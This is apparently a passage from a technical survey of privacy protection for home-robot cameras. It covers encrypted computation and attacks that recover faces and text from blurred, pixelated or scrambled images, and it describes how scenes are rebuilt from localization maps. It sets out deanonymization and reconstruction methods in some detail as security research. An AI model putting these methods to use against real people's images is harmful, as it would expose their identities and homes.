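In multi-party computation, several servers each compute on part of the data. Suppose two pixels have values of 120 and 50, and the robot splits them at random into 87 + 33 and 12 + 38. The first server adds 87 and 12 to get 99, and the second adds 33 and 38 to get 71. The robot adds the two results and gets 170, the correct sum, although neither server saw either pixel. Real systems draw the random parts from a range that wraps around like a clock, so that one part alone reveals nothing. The protection fails if the two servers combine their parts.

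Fully homomorphic encryption needs only one server. The robot encrypts the image and keeps the key, the server computes on the encrypted data, and the robot decrypts the answer. *PRICE* (2026), a paper on classifying encrypted images, presents using a single server as the main advantage of this encryption over multi-party methods, since nobody has to coordinate several parties.

Either form can offer a proof of privacy, which no obfuscation method described above can. *Snail* (Choncholas, Kachana and colleagues, 2024) uses a standard test, under which a server learns nothing from the messages it receives if a program that has never seen the picture could produce messages that look just like them. The proof holds against any restoration network, and against any future method that does not break the encryption itself. It assumes that the servers follow the agreed steps, even if their operators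 are curious about the data.

Running a neural network on encrypted data takes longer than running it on unencrypted data. A common form of homomorphic encryption can add and multiply encrypted numbers, but a neural network also needs other operations, such as setting negative numbers to zero. Engineers replace these with formulas that use only addition and multiplication. After a certain number of multiplications in a row, the server must also refresh the encrypted data, which is slow.

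The first version of *Orion* (2023) ran an object detector on encrypted pictures of 448×448 pixels. In *Peregrine*, Ling, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran YOLOv5n, a small and normally fast detector, on an encrypted picture of 512×512 pixels. This took 8,890 seconds, or nearly two and a half hours, on a single processor thread, even without the detector's final stage. Adapting the detector for encryption reduced its average precision modestly, from 45.7 to 42.7. They expect graphics processors or specialised chips to make detection up to about a thousand times faster. Even then, each picture would take about nine seconds, in which a vacuum moving at 30 centimetres a second would travel nearly three metres.

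Encrypting only part of an image can save time. *Encrypt What Matters* (2026) reduced the time for an image classifier's encrypted calculation from 4,518 seconds to 251 by encrypting only a region of 32×32 pixels. The server can read the rest of the picture, so the robot has to choose the right region. If it misses a face, that face is as exposed as it would be with selective blurring.

Choncholas and colleagues gave the servers a smaller job. Their robot, Turbo the Snail, finds distinctive points in each picture on board and uses the servers only to calculate its position from them. Normally this calculation starts with a guess, measures how badly the map fits the picture, and corrects the guess many times. Turbo runs each correction as a separate secure calculation, which suits a moving robot because it has to keep finding its position anyway. This made it more than a hundred times faster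 than converting the usual method directly into a secure calculation. It was the first robot to offload localization without revealing its pictures, map or position to the servers, though the researchers don't recommend the method where timing is critical.

Encryption becomes practical sooner if the robot recognises objects itself. *Sarus* (Hasan and Vassilev, 2026) considers how vehicles from several makers could pool what they detect without showing each other their results. Each vehicle recognises objects, summarises them as a few numbers for each square of a shared grid, and encrypts the summary. The server only has to combine the summaries, which Hasan and Vassilev conclude is feasible in real time. A home robot could divide the work in the same way, but only if it has enough computing power to recognise the objects.

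Secure computation also works only when the receiver is a program. Remote operators and labellers have to see a picture, so secure computation would not have protected the Roomba testers.

### If someone takes over the robot

All these methods start with a sharp image or a detailed scan in the robot's memory and assume that the robot's computer can be trusted. Xu and Ayday state that they do not protect against a compromise of the robot's perception software. An intruder in that software can take the originals, as with software blurring. Secure computation doesn't help, because the robot also holds the key. The researchers who watched through the Deebot X2's camera would have seen just as much if the vacuum had sent its maker only floor plans.

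*The Need for Inherently Privacy-Preserving Vision in Trustworthy Autonomous Systems* calls for protection against an intruder with full remote access. Local processing cannot offer that, but if the robot erases each frame as soon as it has used it, the intruder sees only what the camera captures after the break-in. Keeping frames for later training would expose those earlier images too.

Trusting the robot's computer also means trusting whoever can update it. A maker that promises to upload only floor plans could start uploading pictures after the next software update, and the owner would see no difference in the robot. An expert monitoring the robot's network traffic could see how much data leaves the house, but not what the data contains if it is encrypted.

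## Can blurred, pixelated and low-resolution images be restored?

Many of the methods described so far leave a blurred, pixelated or very small picture that someone could see or steal. Their protection depends on whether an attacker can recover the original. Some operations are easier to reverse than others, even when the results look equally unreadable.

### Blur weakens detail and pixelation discards it

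Suppose a row of pixels alternates between light, with a value of 100, and dark, with a value of 0. A blur replaces each pixel with 0.6 of its own value plus 0.2 of each neighbour's, and the row wraps round so that the last pixel is next to the first. The light pixels become 60 and the dark ones 40. The average is still 50, but the values now differ from it by 10 instead of 50, so the blur has cut the contrast to a fifth.

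Any row of pixels is a sum of wave patterns, and this blur multiplies each pattern by a fixed number:

remaining strength = 0.6 + 0.4 × cos(2π / wavelength in pixels)

The one-pixel stripes have the shortest possible wavelength, two pixels, and the lowest remaining strength, 0.2. Anyone who knows the weights can recover the row by dividing each pattern by its remaining strength. The only obstacle is the rounding error from saving the blurred values as whole numbers. That error is at most half a brightness level, and the division magnifies it at most fivefold, to 2.5 levels out of 255, which nobody would notice.

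Pixelating the same stripes in blocks of two produces a row of 50s. A plain grey row gives the same result, so it is impossible to calculate from the pixelated row which one was the original.

The difference is less clear-cut for a heavy blur. The Gaussian blur that Butler and colleagues used to hide print had a σ of 5 pixels. It leaves 58% of the strength of a pattern that repeats every 30 pixels, but only 0.7% if the pattern repeats every 10. Even a black-to-white pattern at the 10-pixel spacing would then vary by less than one brightness level either way, so rounding destroys most of it. A heavy blur saved as an ordinary image loses fine detail permanently, much as pixelation does. An attacker can still recover the broader patterns, which may be enough to read large characters.

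### Searching for the picture behind the blur

In *Privacy Blur* (December 2025), Mahloujifar, Kokhlikyan and colleagues at Meta attacked widely used blurring software, concentrating on PIL, an image library. PIL approximates a Gaussian blur by averaging along the rows three times and down the columns three times, rounding after each pass, so simple division doesn't undo it.

Their attack never runs the blur backwards. It starts with random noise as a first guess, blurs the guess with a copy of the same code, and compares the result with the released image:

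find the x that minimises ‖y − G(x, p)‖

Here y is the released image, x is the guess, G is the blurring code and p is its settings. The program calculates how to change each pixel of the guess to reduce the mismatch, makes the changes, and repeats this 5,000 times. Rounding interferes with this calculation because a tiny change to a pixel usually leaves its rounded value the same, so the program ignores rounding when it calculates the changes.

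The attacker must know the exact obfuscation code and its settings. If the software blurred only part of the picture, the attacker must also know the mask and how the software blended its edges. Mahloujifar and colleagues admit that this is a strong assumption, but note that some datasets come with their obfuscation code and that an attacker may be able to guess the mask by looking at the picture. The assumption is as reasonable for a mass-produced robot as it was for a mass-produced lens.

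The researchers tested the attack on 400 number plates, house numbers from Google Street View (the SVHN dataset) and handwritten digits (MNIST). The table shows the percentage of characters that software trained on clear images read correctly before and after the attack. A 4×4 grid means the whole picture was reduced to 16 flat blocks.

| Obfuscation | Plates, before → after | House numbers, before → after | Handwritten digits, before → after |
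|---|---|---|---|
| Light blur | 35 → 88 | 57 → 84 | 48 → 80 |
| Heavier blur | 26 → 60 | 30 → 55 | 13 → 59 |
| Pixelation, 4×4 grid | 24.6 → 24.6 | 26 → 26 | 24 → 23 |

The software scored 22% even on plates reduced to a single flat colour, perhaps because it was trained on European plates, which have a fixed format. A score of 24.6% is therefore little better than guessing. The attack fails on pixelation because too many images match its search target once they are pixelated. Even the pixelated image itself matches, since pixelating it again changes nothing.

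The comparison favours pixelation, because 16 blocks for a whole plate is very coarse, while the light blur's radius was only a fiftieth of the plate's diagonal. The heavier blur is better evidence, because before the attack the software read those plates almost as badly as the pixelated ones. Afterwards it read 60% of the characters, so an unreadable image can still contain most of its text.

Mahloujifar and colleagues measured the attack only on text, because trying to identify real people from obscured faces would raise ethical concerns. They illustrate the attack on a few photographs of faces but don't report whether anyone could be recognised in them.

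### Choosing from a list

An attacker doesn't have to restore a pixelated image to read a number plate in it. Each character is one of a few dozen possibilities, so the attacker only needs to work out which characters would match the image when pixelated.

Two studies from 2016 established this kind of attack. Hill and colleagues used a statistical model to read pixelated letters and numbers in printed documents. In *Defeating Image Obfuscation with Deep Learning*, McPherson, Shokri and Shmatikov (2016) obscured clear, labelled photographs with the tool they wanted to defeat, then trained a neural network to name the person or object in the obscured versions. They didn't need to know how YouTube's face blur worked, because they could run their own pictures through it.

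The network identified the right person out of 40 in 57% of cases after YouTube's blur and in over 95% after pixelation, compared with 2.5% for random guessing. With 530 celebrities and pixelation in squares 16 pixels wide, it was right 57% of the time, compared with 0.19% for guessing.

These results are worrying for very-low-resolution cameras. The portraits of the 40 people measured 92×112 pixels, so squares 16 pixels wide reduce each one to about 6×7 blocks. A face 40 centimetres from the Bonn group's 16×16 camera would be about five pixels wide, which is not much coarser. The test was easier than a real home in that the training and test photographs came from the same small collection, but a home has far fewer than 40 residents to tell apart.

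Mahloujifar and colleagues ran the same kind of attack on digits. The table shows how often a classifier trained on obscured examples chose the right digit.

| Obfuscation | Handwritten digits (%) | House numbers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Light blur | 98 | 84 |
| Heavier blur | 96 | 72 |
| Pixelation, 4×4 grid | 84 | 55 |
| Pixelation, 2×2 grid | 51 | 24 |
| One flat colour | 22 | 20 |

After the restoration attack, software could read only 23% of the handwritten digits pixelated on a 4×4 grid, but the classifier read 84%. An image that cannot be restored may therefore still be easy for a classifier to read. House numbers were harder because they vary more in colour, font and background. On a 2×2 grid, the classifier did little better on them than it did with a single flat colour.

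Mahloujifar and colleagues consider this attack less realistic because the attacker needs many correctly labeled obscured images. But McPherson and colleagues made their own by obscuring clear pictures, and anyone with a copy of the robot's software could do the same.

### What added noise proves

Liyue Fan's DP-Pix method pixelates a picture and then adds random noise to each block. The noise makes it possible to prove a limit on what any attacker can learn.

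Mahloujifar and colleagues think of each person as a collection of possible pictures, taken from different angles and in different light. They measure how easily an observer could tell two people's collections apart with a quantity called the Rényi divergence, which is zero if the collections are indistinguishable and grows as they differ more. A perfectly reversible blur leaves the divergence unchanged, and blackout reduces it to zero. Pixelation never increases it but may not reduce it either, since an all-black picture and an all-white one are just as different afterwards. For DP-Pix they prove that:

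divergence ≤ α × W² / σ²

W measures how different the two people's original pictures are, σ is the strength of the noise, and α sets how much weight rare but revealing outputs get. The limit holds no matter how good the attacker's network is.

It doesn't prove that the protection is strong enough. The tests used a σ of 0.04, or about 10 brightness levels out of 255 if brightness runs from 0 to 1. If two people's faces differ by 0.1 in each of 16 blocks, W² is at least 16 × 0.1², or 0.16. Since σ² is 0.0016, the limit is at least 100α, which is far too high to guarantee anything.

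In the tests, the noise only slightly reduced the classifier's accuracy. On a 4×4 grid, the classifier correctly identified 81% of handwritten digits with noise and 84% without it. For house numbers, it identified 49% with noise and 55% without. Restoration failed on DP-Pix too, but the researchers had designed that attack for methods without randomness, and they say that noise requires a different attack.

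The limit also covers only one picture. If a parked robot films a sleeping person and adds fresh noise to every frame, an attacker can average 100 frames, which cuts the noise to a tenth and makes the limit a hundred times weaker.

### A plausible face or the right one

A huge number of different faces shrink to the same 5×5 image. A generative network that enlarges this image generates a realistic face that fits the pixels, but many other faces fit them too, so the result may be a sharp, convincing picture of a stranger. *How important are faces for person re-identification?* (2020) concluded that super-resolution cannot reveal the true face and that a strong Gaussian blur effectively removes its detail.

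Researchers can test whether a restored face is the right one by using a face-recognition network to pick the person from a gallery that includes other photographs of them. They compare the network's success rate with random guessing and with its success rate on the unrestored image. If restoration doesn't improve recognition, the added detail is probably invented. *Concealing the identity of faces in oblique images* (2018) ran this test with a gallery of clear photographs and again with a gallery that had been through the same enlargement as the restored faces. The attacker did better with the second gallery, so testing against clear photographs alone can underestimate the risk.

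In *Restoring Gaussian Blurred Face Images for Deanonymization Attacks*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2025) blurred 256×256-pixel face photographs so heavily (σ of about 12.5 pixels) that their recognition network could not identify anyone.

The Revelio attack restores faces using a diffusion model guided by the blurred picture. The model was trained on 28,000 photographs of 6,084 people, each paired with a blurred copy. Because the results vary, Revelio restores each new face 50 times, finds the closest person in the database each time, and chooses the person matched most often.

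They compared it with three general face restorers and with the network from *Fantômas* (2022), a study of how to reverse face anonymisation, which they retrained for the heavier blur. They also tested a classifier trained directly on blurred faces, as McPherson and colleagues had done. The 97 test photographs showed 50 people who appeared elsewhere in the database.

| Attack on heavily blurred faces | Right person (%) | PSNR (decibels) |
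|---|---|---|
| No restoration | 0 | 19.4 |
| PULSE | 0 | 17.3 |
| GFP-GAN | 1 | 19.9 |
| DifFace | 1 | 20.5 |
| *Fantômas*, retrained | 8 | 22.1 |
| Classifier trained on blurred faces | 51.5 | – |
| Revelio | 95.9 | 24.8 |

The general restorers produced faces of the wrong people, as the 2020 paper predicted. Revelio succeeded because it used knowledge of the blur and other photographs of the same people. Some of the detail in its pictures may come from those photographs rather than the blurred image, but the blur has still failed to protect anyone Revelio correctly identifies.

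PSNR would have been a poor measure of this danger. DifFace scored 25.3 decibels on a lighter blur, higher than Revelio scored on the heavy one, but only 37% of the faces DifFace restored matched the right person.

Revelio can't identify someone who isn't in its database, but it can still restore their face. Zhai and colleagues tried this on 91 such people and judged the results very similar to the originals. Measured by a recognition network, most of the restored faces were about as close to the true identity as DifFace's restorations of lightly blurred faces. A friend or neighbour might therefore recognise some of them, though the researchers didn't test this.

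Keeping the width of the blurring window secret would not help much, because a small network estimated it from the picture alone with an average error of less than one pixel. Compressing the lightly blurred pictures as JPEG files reduced correct matches from 100% to 0%, but matches recovered to 89% once the researchers trained Revelio on compressed pictures. Random noise also reduced matches to 0%, but the researchers did not retrain Revelio to handle it. They recommend covering the whole face with a black or white square.

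Most of the test pictures were high-quality portraits taken from the front. A robot vacuum usually photographs faces from below and from farther away, so an attack on its pictures would probably succeed less often. But an attacker who targets one family may find plenty of photographs of them on social media.

In the Bonn group's privacy test, a vision-language model found nothing readable in 16×16 images, even after a network had enlarged them. At 32×32, enlargement raised the share of images in which the model found readable private content from 34% to 51%, according to *Privacy-Preserving Semantic Segmentation from Ultra-Low-Resolution RGB Inputs*. The model did not check whether this content was correct, so some of it may be an artifact of the enlargement.

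### Many frames from a moving camera

All these attacks use a single picture, but a robot records video as it moves, so each frame averages slightly different patches of the scene. *Privacy-Preserving Human Activity Recognition from Extreme Low Resolution* made shifted coarse images from sharp ones for training. An attacker can do the reverse and combine many coarse images into a single sharp image.

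Suppose four neighbouring pixels have the values 10, 30, 50 and 20. Pixelation in pairs gives 20 and 35. When the camera moves by one pixel, the two middle pixels fall into the same block and give 40. If the attacker also knows that the first pixel is 10, perhaps because it was outside the pixelated area in another frame, the rest follow:

- second pixel: 2 × 20 − 10 = 30
- third pixel: 2 × 40 − 30 = 50
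- fourth pixel: 2 × 35 − 50 = 20

Without the known pixel, the values 15, 25, 55 and 15 would fit equally well. The attacker would then have to assume something about real images, such as that neighbouring pixels are usually similar.

Cavedon, Foschini and Vigna (2011), in *Getting the Face Behind the Squares*, turned this into a practical attack on pixelated video. Leaving out a small correction for rounding, their program minimises:

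‖Px − b‖² + α × TV(x)

Here x is the unknown picture, P records which pixels each square averages in each frame, and b lists the colours of the squares. TV adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, so the second term penalises noisy pictures.

They tried it on two videos from an ordinary handheld camcorder. The first showed a number plate pixelated into squares 4 pixels wide, for four seconds (120 frames). The person filming tried to stand still, but small hand movements were enough to make the plate readable again. The second showed a face pixelated into squares 8 pixels wide, for ten seconds. The program discarded about 50 of the 300 frames because they fitted badly, including some in which the person blinked. The researchers considered the restored face clearly identifiable, but they did not run an identity test.

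They also found in simulations that the error grew in proportion to the width of the squares, which they increased to 15 pixels. With squares 10 pixels wide, a complete set of shifts takes 100 frames, but the method still worked well with a random half of those frames.

The 2011 program needed a still subject and a camera that only moved sideways, up or down, or turned slightly. It could not handle the change in an object's apparent size as a robot drives towards it, although Cavedon and colleagues suggested tracking the camera in three dimensions to deal with more complicated movement. A robot that turns on the spot comes closer to meeting the program's conditions. Many robots also record their own movements, which would help an attacker line up the frames.

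The program lined up the frames by tracking the sharp part of the picture around the squares. Selective hiding also leaves the surroundings sharp, so a pixelated face in a robot's video may be vulnerable to this attack. Blacking out the face instead leaves no averages for the attacker to combine.

A 16×16 camera image has no sharp detail to track, but the Bonn group's later system adds a detailed depth image that could be tracked instead. The attack would still be much harder than in 2011. Shrinking a picture from 384×384 to 16×16 averages squares 24 pixels wide, so a complete set of shifts would take 24², or 576, frames, which is at least 19 seconds of video at 30 frames per second. Rounding would also degrade the result more than in any of the 2011 tests. The Bonn group tested only single frames, so their results don't show whether 16×16 video is safe.

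### Undoing a learned scrambler

Some methods train a network to scramble pictures so that people can't understand them but another network can still use them. An attacker can undo this in the same way as with the Milan obfuscator and the changing lens, by running their own pictures through the scrambler and training a network on the resulting pairs to recover the originals. An attacker can also use pairs to identify someone without restoring the picture. In *On the Importance of Conditioning for Privacy-Preserving Data Augmentation* (2025), a network trained on photographs and their synthetic replacements found the right person 68% of the time, because the replacements preserved many edges.

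Tanwar, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Bit-ViP*, used this attack on an earlier scrambler that was supposed to hide people's appearance but keep their actions recognisable. In the examples they show, the attack brought the private details back. Their own method, Bit-ViP, has no trained scrambler and adds fresh randomness to every picture. It works as follows:

- It divides the picture into blocks and writes each pixel's brightness as eight binary digits. A brightness of 200, for example, is 11001000.
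- It changes only the first four digits, which carry most of the information. In this example they account for 192 of the 200.
- For each of these four positions, it treats the digits across a block as a table of 0s and 1s, splits the table into two matrices, adds random noise to both and multiplies them together again.
- It turns every result above the average into 1 and the rest into 0, then puts the brightness values back together.
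- Finally, it adds more noise to every pixel.

The conversion to 0s and 1s discards information, and the random noise makes the same picture come out differently each time. A network trained on pairs therefore has no exact inverse to learn. It could still learn to estimate the most likely original, as Restormer did for a lens that changed with every frame.

Bit-ViP makes pictures less useful for training other networks. On one standard video dataset, a network trained to recognise actions scored 79.1% with clear pictures, 71.1% with Bit-ViP in 5×5 blocks and 56.7% in 40×40 blocks. The method is also slow, taking 81 seconds for a 256×256-pixel picture with the small blocks and 1.1 seconds with the large ones, so it is better suited to preparing training data than to a robot's live video.

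The evidence that Bit-ViP resists attack is thin. Tanwar and colleagues show an example of a failed reconstruction but report no recovery score or identity test, and they acknowledge that 5×5 blocks leave some edges and signs of activity visible. They also measure entropy, the randomness of the brightness values, on a scale of 0 to 8. Bit-ViP scored 7.50 to 7.66, but the clear originals scored 7.12, and shrunken pictures, which they consider insecure, scored 7.59.

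They argue that larger blocks are safer because each one uses more random numbers. But by their own formula, a whole picture of 200×200 pixels uses fewer random numbers with 40×40 blocks (680,800) than with 5×5 blocks (731,200). Larger blocks may well hide more, but the number of random numbers used isn't evidence for that.

Bit-ViP's formal guarantee comes from differential privacy, which limits how much a change in the input can alter the probability of any output. At the setting used in the tests, changing one block can alter that probability by a factor of at most 1.65. A face that covers 16 blocks has a much weaker guarantee, because the limits for each block multiply to a factor of nearly 3,000.

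Tanwar and colleagues also exclude attacks that use generative models to produce a plausible picture from the scrambled one, as Revelio does, and leave them to future work.

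## Can a scene be rebuilt from the maps robots use to find their position?

A robot can delete every photograph it takes and still keep a detailed record of a home in the map it uses for visual localization, which looks to a person like a cloud of dots. Engineers usually discard the photographs once the software has built the map, partly for privacy. Speciale, Schönberger and colleagues (2019), in *Privacy Preserving Image-Based Localization*, note that devices such as the Roomba build maps continuously in the background, often without their owners' knowledge. They expected companies to store more of these maps in the cloud and share them between devices.

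### What a map stores

Many of these maps come from a method called structure from motion. The software finds distinctive spots, such as the corner of a picture frame, that appear in several photographs of the same place. It then calculates each spot's three-dimensional position from the different viewing angles. The map stores this position with a descriptor, a list of numbers summarising the patch of image around the spot. SIFT, a long-established type of descriptor, has 128 numbers. SuperPoint, a newer type, comes from a neural network.

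To use the map, the robot computes descriptors for the spots in its current view and looks for map points with similar descriptors. The camera's position and orientation have six unknowns. Each match provides two equations, one for the point's row in the image and one for its column, so the robot needs at least three matches. In practice it collects many more, because some are wrong, and keeps the position and orientation that agree with the most matches.

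### From points to pictures

A map like this contains enough information to draw the room, as Pittaluga, Koppal and colleagues showed in *Revealing Scenes by Inverting Structure from Motion Reconstructions* (2019). Their attacker chooses a viewpoint and calculates where each map point would appear from there. The attacker then writes the point's distance, descriptor and colour (if the map includes it) into that pixel and leaves all the other pixels empty. Three neural networks turn the result into a picture:

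- The first removes points that a nearer object would hide. Geometry alone can't do this reliably, because the map may have too few points on the nearer object to show that it is there.
- The second paints a rough colour picture.
- The third adds finer detail.

The researchers trained the networks on 441 scenes and tested them on 139 others. For indoor scenes, the second network's pictures had an SSIM of 0.59 when the map included both descriptors and colours, 0.54 without the colours, and 0.20 with neither. Deleting the colours is therefore a weak defence, especially since the third network fills in plausible ones. Thinning out the map doesn't help much either, because a map with descriptors and colours but only a fifth of the points still gave 0.54. The pictures show textures in bathrooms and bedrooms, although edges are blurred and wavy where points are scarce. The attacker can also choose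 viewpoints that no camera ever had, and so take a virtual tour of the home.

The attack doesn't recover moving objects, because structure from motion keeps only points that stay in the same place. A stolen map therefore reveals the rooms and their contents but not the people who walked through them. People can appear in the data a robot sends to a localization server, because that data describes everything in the current view. *Analysis and Mitigations of Reverse Engineering Attacks on Local Feature Descriptors* (2021) shows that an attacker can rebuild a single image from its points and descriptors alone, and tests this on three kinds of descriptor.

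### Replacing points with lines

The 2019 attack requires the position where each map point would appear in the picture. Speciale and colleagues proposed hiding these positions by replacing each point with a line drawn through it in a random direction. The map keeps the line and the point's descriptor but not the point itself. The point could be anywhere on its line, so an attacker lacks the image positions that the networks need as input.

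The robot can still find its position. When it matches a spot in its view to a line in the map, the ray from the camera through that spot must cross the line. Each match gives one equation instead of two, so the robot needs at least six matches instead of three. *Privacy Preserving Visual SLAM* (Shibuya, Sumikura and Sakurada, 2020) used line maps in a system that tracks a camera and improves the map in real time. The same idea can protect the current view if the robot draws a random line through each spot in the image and sends the server only the lines and descriptors.

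Speciale and colleagues left the descriptors unchanged. They thought that hiding these was worth exploring but beyond the scope of their paper.

### The attack on random lines

A single line doesn't reveal where along it the original point lies. But the points in a room lie on surfaces such as walls and tables, so most have close neighbours. In *How Privacy-Preserving are Line Clouds?*, Chelani, Kahl and Sattler (2021) used this closeness to recover the points.

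Suppose two points are 10 centimetres apart, each with a random line through it. The attacker estimates the first point's position as the place on its line that is closest to the second line. In a million simulated pairs, this estimate was less than 10 centimetres from the first point in almost 80% of cases. If a point has 50 neighbours within 10 centimetres, about 40 of the 50 estimates should fall within 10 centimetres of it and form a cluster.

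The attacker also has to work out which lines pass through neighbouring points. Two random lines in three dimensions usually miss each other, but lines through neighbouring points can't be farther apart than the points are. The attack therefore starts with the few hundred lines that pass closest to the target line and looks for the densest cluster of position estimates. It then uses the estimated positions to choose better neighbours and repeats the search. The recovered points were accurate enough for the 2019 networks to produce recognisable pictures.

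This attack doesn't work on lines in a flat image, where any two lines cross unless they are parallel, so a small gap between them no longer identifies neighbours. It also fails on very sparse line maps, so these can be safe even though sparse point maps are not. However, sparser maps also make localization less accurate.

### Four later schemes

Other researchers then looked for ways to hide points that would be harder to undo:

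- Paired-point lines join two map points chosen at random. Each line carries two descriptors, and the attacker doesn't know which belongs to which point.
- Ray clouds draw each line through a map point and one of two fixed centres, so the directions are no longer random.
- The plane method divides the points among three servers and keeps only one coordinate of each. A server that knows only a point's height has in effect replaced the point with a horizontal plane.
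- Coordinate swapping pairs up points at random and exchanges one coordinate. For example, (1, 5) and (4, 2) become (1, 2) and (4, 5), which are both false positions.

### Finding a point from its neighbours

All these schemes have a weakness in common, according to Chelani, Benbihi and colleagues (2024), in *Obfuscation Based Privacy Preserving Representations are Recoverable Using Neighborhood Information*. Each one leaves the attacker with a set of places where a point could be, such as a line or a plane. The true position is close to the point's neighbours, so it must also be close to the lines or planes that contain them. The attack picks the position x in the point's own set that minimises:

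sum over all neighbours of (distance from x to the neighbour's set)²

Suppose a point at (0, 0) has become the line y = 0. It has neighbours at (0.1, 0.2) and (−0.3, −0.1), which have become the lines x = 0.1 and x = −0.3. A position (t, 0) on the first line is |t − 0.1| from one neighbour's line and |t + 0.3| from the other's, so the attacker minimises:

(t − 0.1)² + (t + 0.3)²

The lowest value is at the average of 0.1 and −0.3, which is −0.1. The attacker's answer is therefore (−0.1, 0), an error of 0.1, reached without learning where the neighbours are on their own lines. More neighbours usually help, because those on opposite sides of the point balance each other. A third neighbour on the line x = 0.2 would bring the average to 0.

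The method needs small changes for the other schemes. For ray clouds, the attacker ignores neighbours whose lines pass through the same centre, because those lines would all give the centre as the answer. For planes, the neighbours on the other two servers supply the two missing coordinates. For swapped coordinates, the attacker first works out which coordinate is false by comparing a group of neighbours, whose true coordinates are similar and whose exchanged ones are scattered.

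In this attack, the attacker identifies neighbouring points from their descriptors, which every scheme has to keep so that the robot can match points. Similar structures appear in many rooms, so some descriptors tend to occur close together. Chelani and colleagues trained a network on indoor scenes to predict from two descriptors whether their points are likely to be neighbours. With SuperPoint, 70% to 80% of the neighbours it chose were correct, compared with about 35% for SIFT. The network was most accurate in highly textured areas, such as text and paintings, which are also more likely to be private than a bare wall.

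### How much the attack recovers from a map

The network can handle only a few thousand descriptors, while a map usually has several hundred thousand. For maps, Chelani and colleagues therefore used the original points to identify the neighbours, instead of using the network to find them. They then replaced some neighbours with wrong ones to test how many errors the attack could tolerate. The table shows the results with SIFT descriptors on 7-Scenes, a standard collection of seven small indoor scenes. Pictures made from the original points had an SSIM of 0.58.

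| Scheme | Points within 10 cm, all neighbours right (%) | Half right (%) | One in five right (%) | SSIM, all right | SSIM, one in five right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random lines | 96 | 96 | 96 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Paired-point lines | 95 | 95 | 94 | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| Ray clouds | 95 | 92 | 79 | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| Planes | 93 | 83 | 21 | 0.55 | 0.43 |
| Swapped coordinates | 88 | 68 | 31 | 0.56 | 0.43 |

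With perfect neighbours, no scheme gave much protection. Planes and swapped coordinates resisted the attack best when the neighbours were unreliable, and the pictures usually became meaningless when fewer than about a third to a half of the neighbours were correct. Neither scheme is clearly better. With half the neighbours correct, swapping resisted better indoors, but in outdoor scenes the attack placed 61% of swapped points within 25 centimetres of their true positions, compared with 33% for planes.

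Random lines are vulnerable in practice because the 2021 attack finds the neighbours from the lines themselves. In a separate comparison on other indoor scenes, it placed 76% of points within 10 centimetres of their true positions. An earlier attack that also uses only geometry placed 49% of the points hidden by paired-point lines within that distance, though Chelani and colleagues call this figure indicative because the attack had done better in its designers' own tests.

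None of these studies has carried out the whole attack on a map protected by planes or swapped coordinates, starting from the descriptors alone. The obstacle is mostly the network's memory use, which better hardware or a more efficient design could overcome. Once the attacker has the neighbours, recovering 700,000 points takes about four minutes on a 64-core processor, even if only a fifth of the neighbours are correct. The plane method also makes the attack harder because the attacker needs data from all three servers. Chelani and colleagues consider such access realistic because localization also needs all three, but someone who breaks into only one server gets a single coordinate for a third of the points.

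### How much it recovers from a robot's current view

Chelani and colleagues could run the whole attack on images, because an image has few enough points for their network to process. The next table compares the neighbours the network chose with a supplied set in which three in four were correct. The images come from 7-Scenes and measure 640×480 pixels.

| Descriptor and scheme | Points within 10 pixels, three in four neighbours right (%) | Points within 10 pixels, learned neighbours (%) | SSIM, original points | SSIM, learned neighbours |
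|---|---|---|---|---|
| SuperPoint, random lines | 61 | 53 | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| SuperPoint, swapped coordinates | 54 | 48 | 0.57 | 0.45 |
| SIFT, random lines | 78 | 47 | 0.74 | 0.57 |
| SIFT, swapped coordinates | 73 | 30 | 0.74 | 0.55 |

For SIFT, perfect neighbours did no better than the supplied set. They placed 75% of points within 10 pixels for random lines and 72% for swapped coordinates, with an SSIM of 0.62 in both cases.

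Even a failed attack has an SSIM score well above zero, so the scores should be compared with those of failed attacks. When only one in ten neighbours was right, the SIFT pictures still scored 0.51 for random lines and 0.52 for swapped coordinates. The learned attack on swapped SIFT points scored 0.55, only slightly better than a failed attack. Its largest improvement over a failed attack was against SuperPoint with random lines, where it scored 0.46 compared with 0.33.

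Chelani and colleagues say that outlines and objects are recognisable in the pictures. They also ran an object detector on pictures made with supplied neighbours. With SIFT and perfect neighbours, the detector found 13% of the plants when random lines hid an image's points, compared with 34% in pictures made from the original points. For maps with paired-point lines, it found 25%, compared with 23% from the original points. The researchers argue that the detection rates understate the leak because people can often recognise objects the detector misses. Even so, the current view seems harder to recover than the map. An error of a few centimetres in a map may shift a point by only a few pixels in the picture, while errors in an image are often larger.

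Sparser points also make this attack less accurate. On larger images from another indoor collection, SuperPoint produced about 312 points per image and SIFT about 1,412. With perfect neighbours and random lines, the attack placed 26% of the SuperPoint points and 67% of the SIFT points within 10 pixels of their true positions. An attacker can make up some of the difference by using fewer neighbours for each point.

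### Making the descriptors less informative

The attack finds neighbours through the descriptors, so an obvious defence is to change them. Some researchers add random noise to each descriptor, and others train new descriptors designed to stop a network from rebuilding the picture. A third method replaces each descriptor with a set of possible ones that includes the original.

These methods usually leave the points where they are, so the neighbour attack has no hidden positions to recover. Their safety depends instead on whether an attack like the one from 2019 can still reconstruct an image from accurate positions and weaker descriptors. According to *Privacy-Preserving Structureless Visual Localization via Image Obfuscation*, less informative descriptors also produce more false matches, which make localization slower and less accurate.

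Removing the descriptors does not fully prevent reconstruction either. In the 2019 tests, images rebuilt from maps with colours but no descriptors had an indoor SSIM of 0.55, about the same as those from maps with descriptors but no colours. Some systems replace descriptors with labels from a segmentation map, but *Revisiting Geometric Obfuscation with Dual Convergent Lines for Privacy-Preserving Image Queries* (Kim, Moon and Hong, 2026) reports that a 2025 attack used a diffusion model to rebuild detailed pictures from those labels.

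Chelani and colleagues suggest hiding both the positions and the descriptors, so that an attacker can't tell which points are neighbours. This is the most logical defence against their attack, but it would have the drawbacks of both methods, and they leave it to future work.

### Lines that lead to the wrong place

Kim and colleagues keep the descriptors and change the lines instead. Their scheme, dual convergent lines, protects only the robot's current view. It uses two fixed anchors, at the midpoints of the image's top and bottom edges. Each point in the left half of the image becomes a line through the top anchor, and each point in the right half becomes a line through the bottom one.

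This makes the neighbour attack fail. Most of a point's neighbours are in the same half of the image, so their lines all meet at the same anchor. The sum of squared distances to those lines is zero there, so the attack returns the anchor instead of the point.

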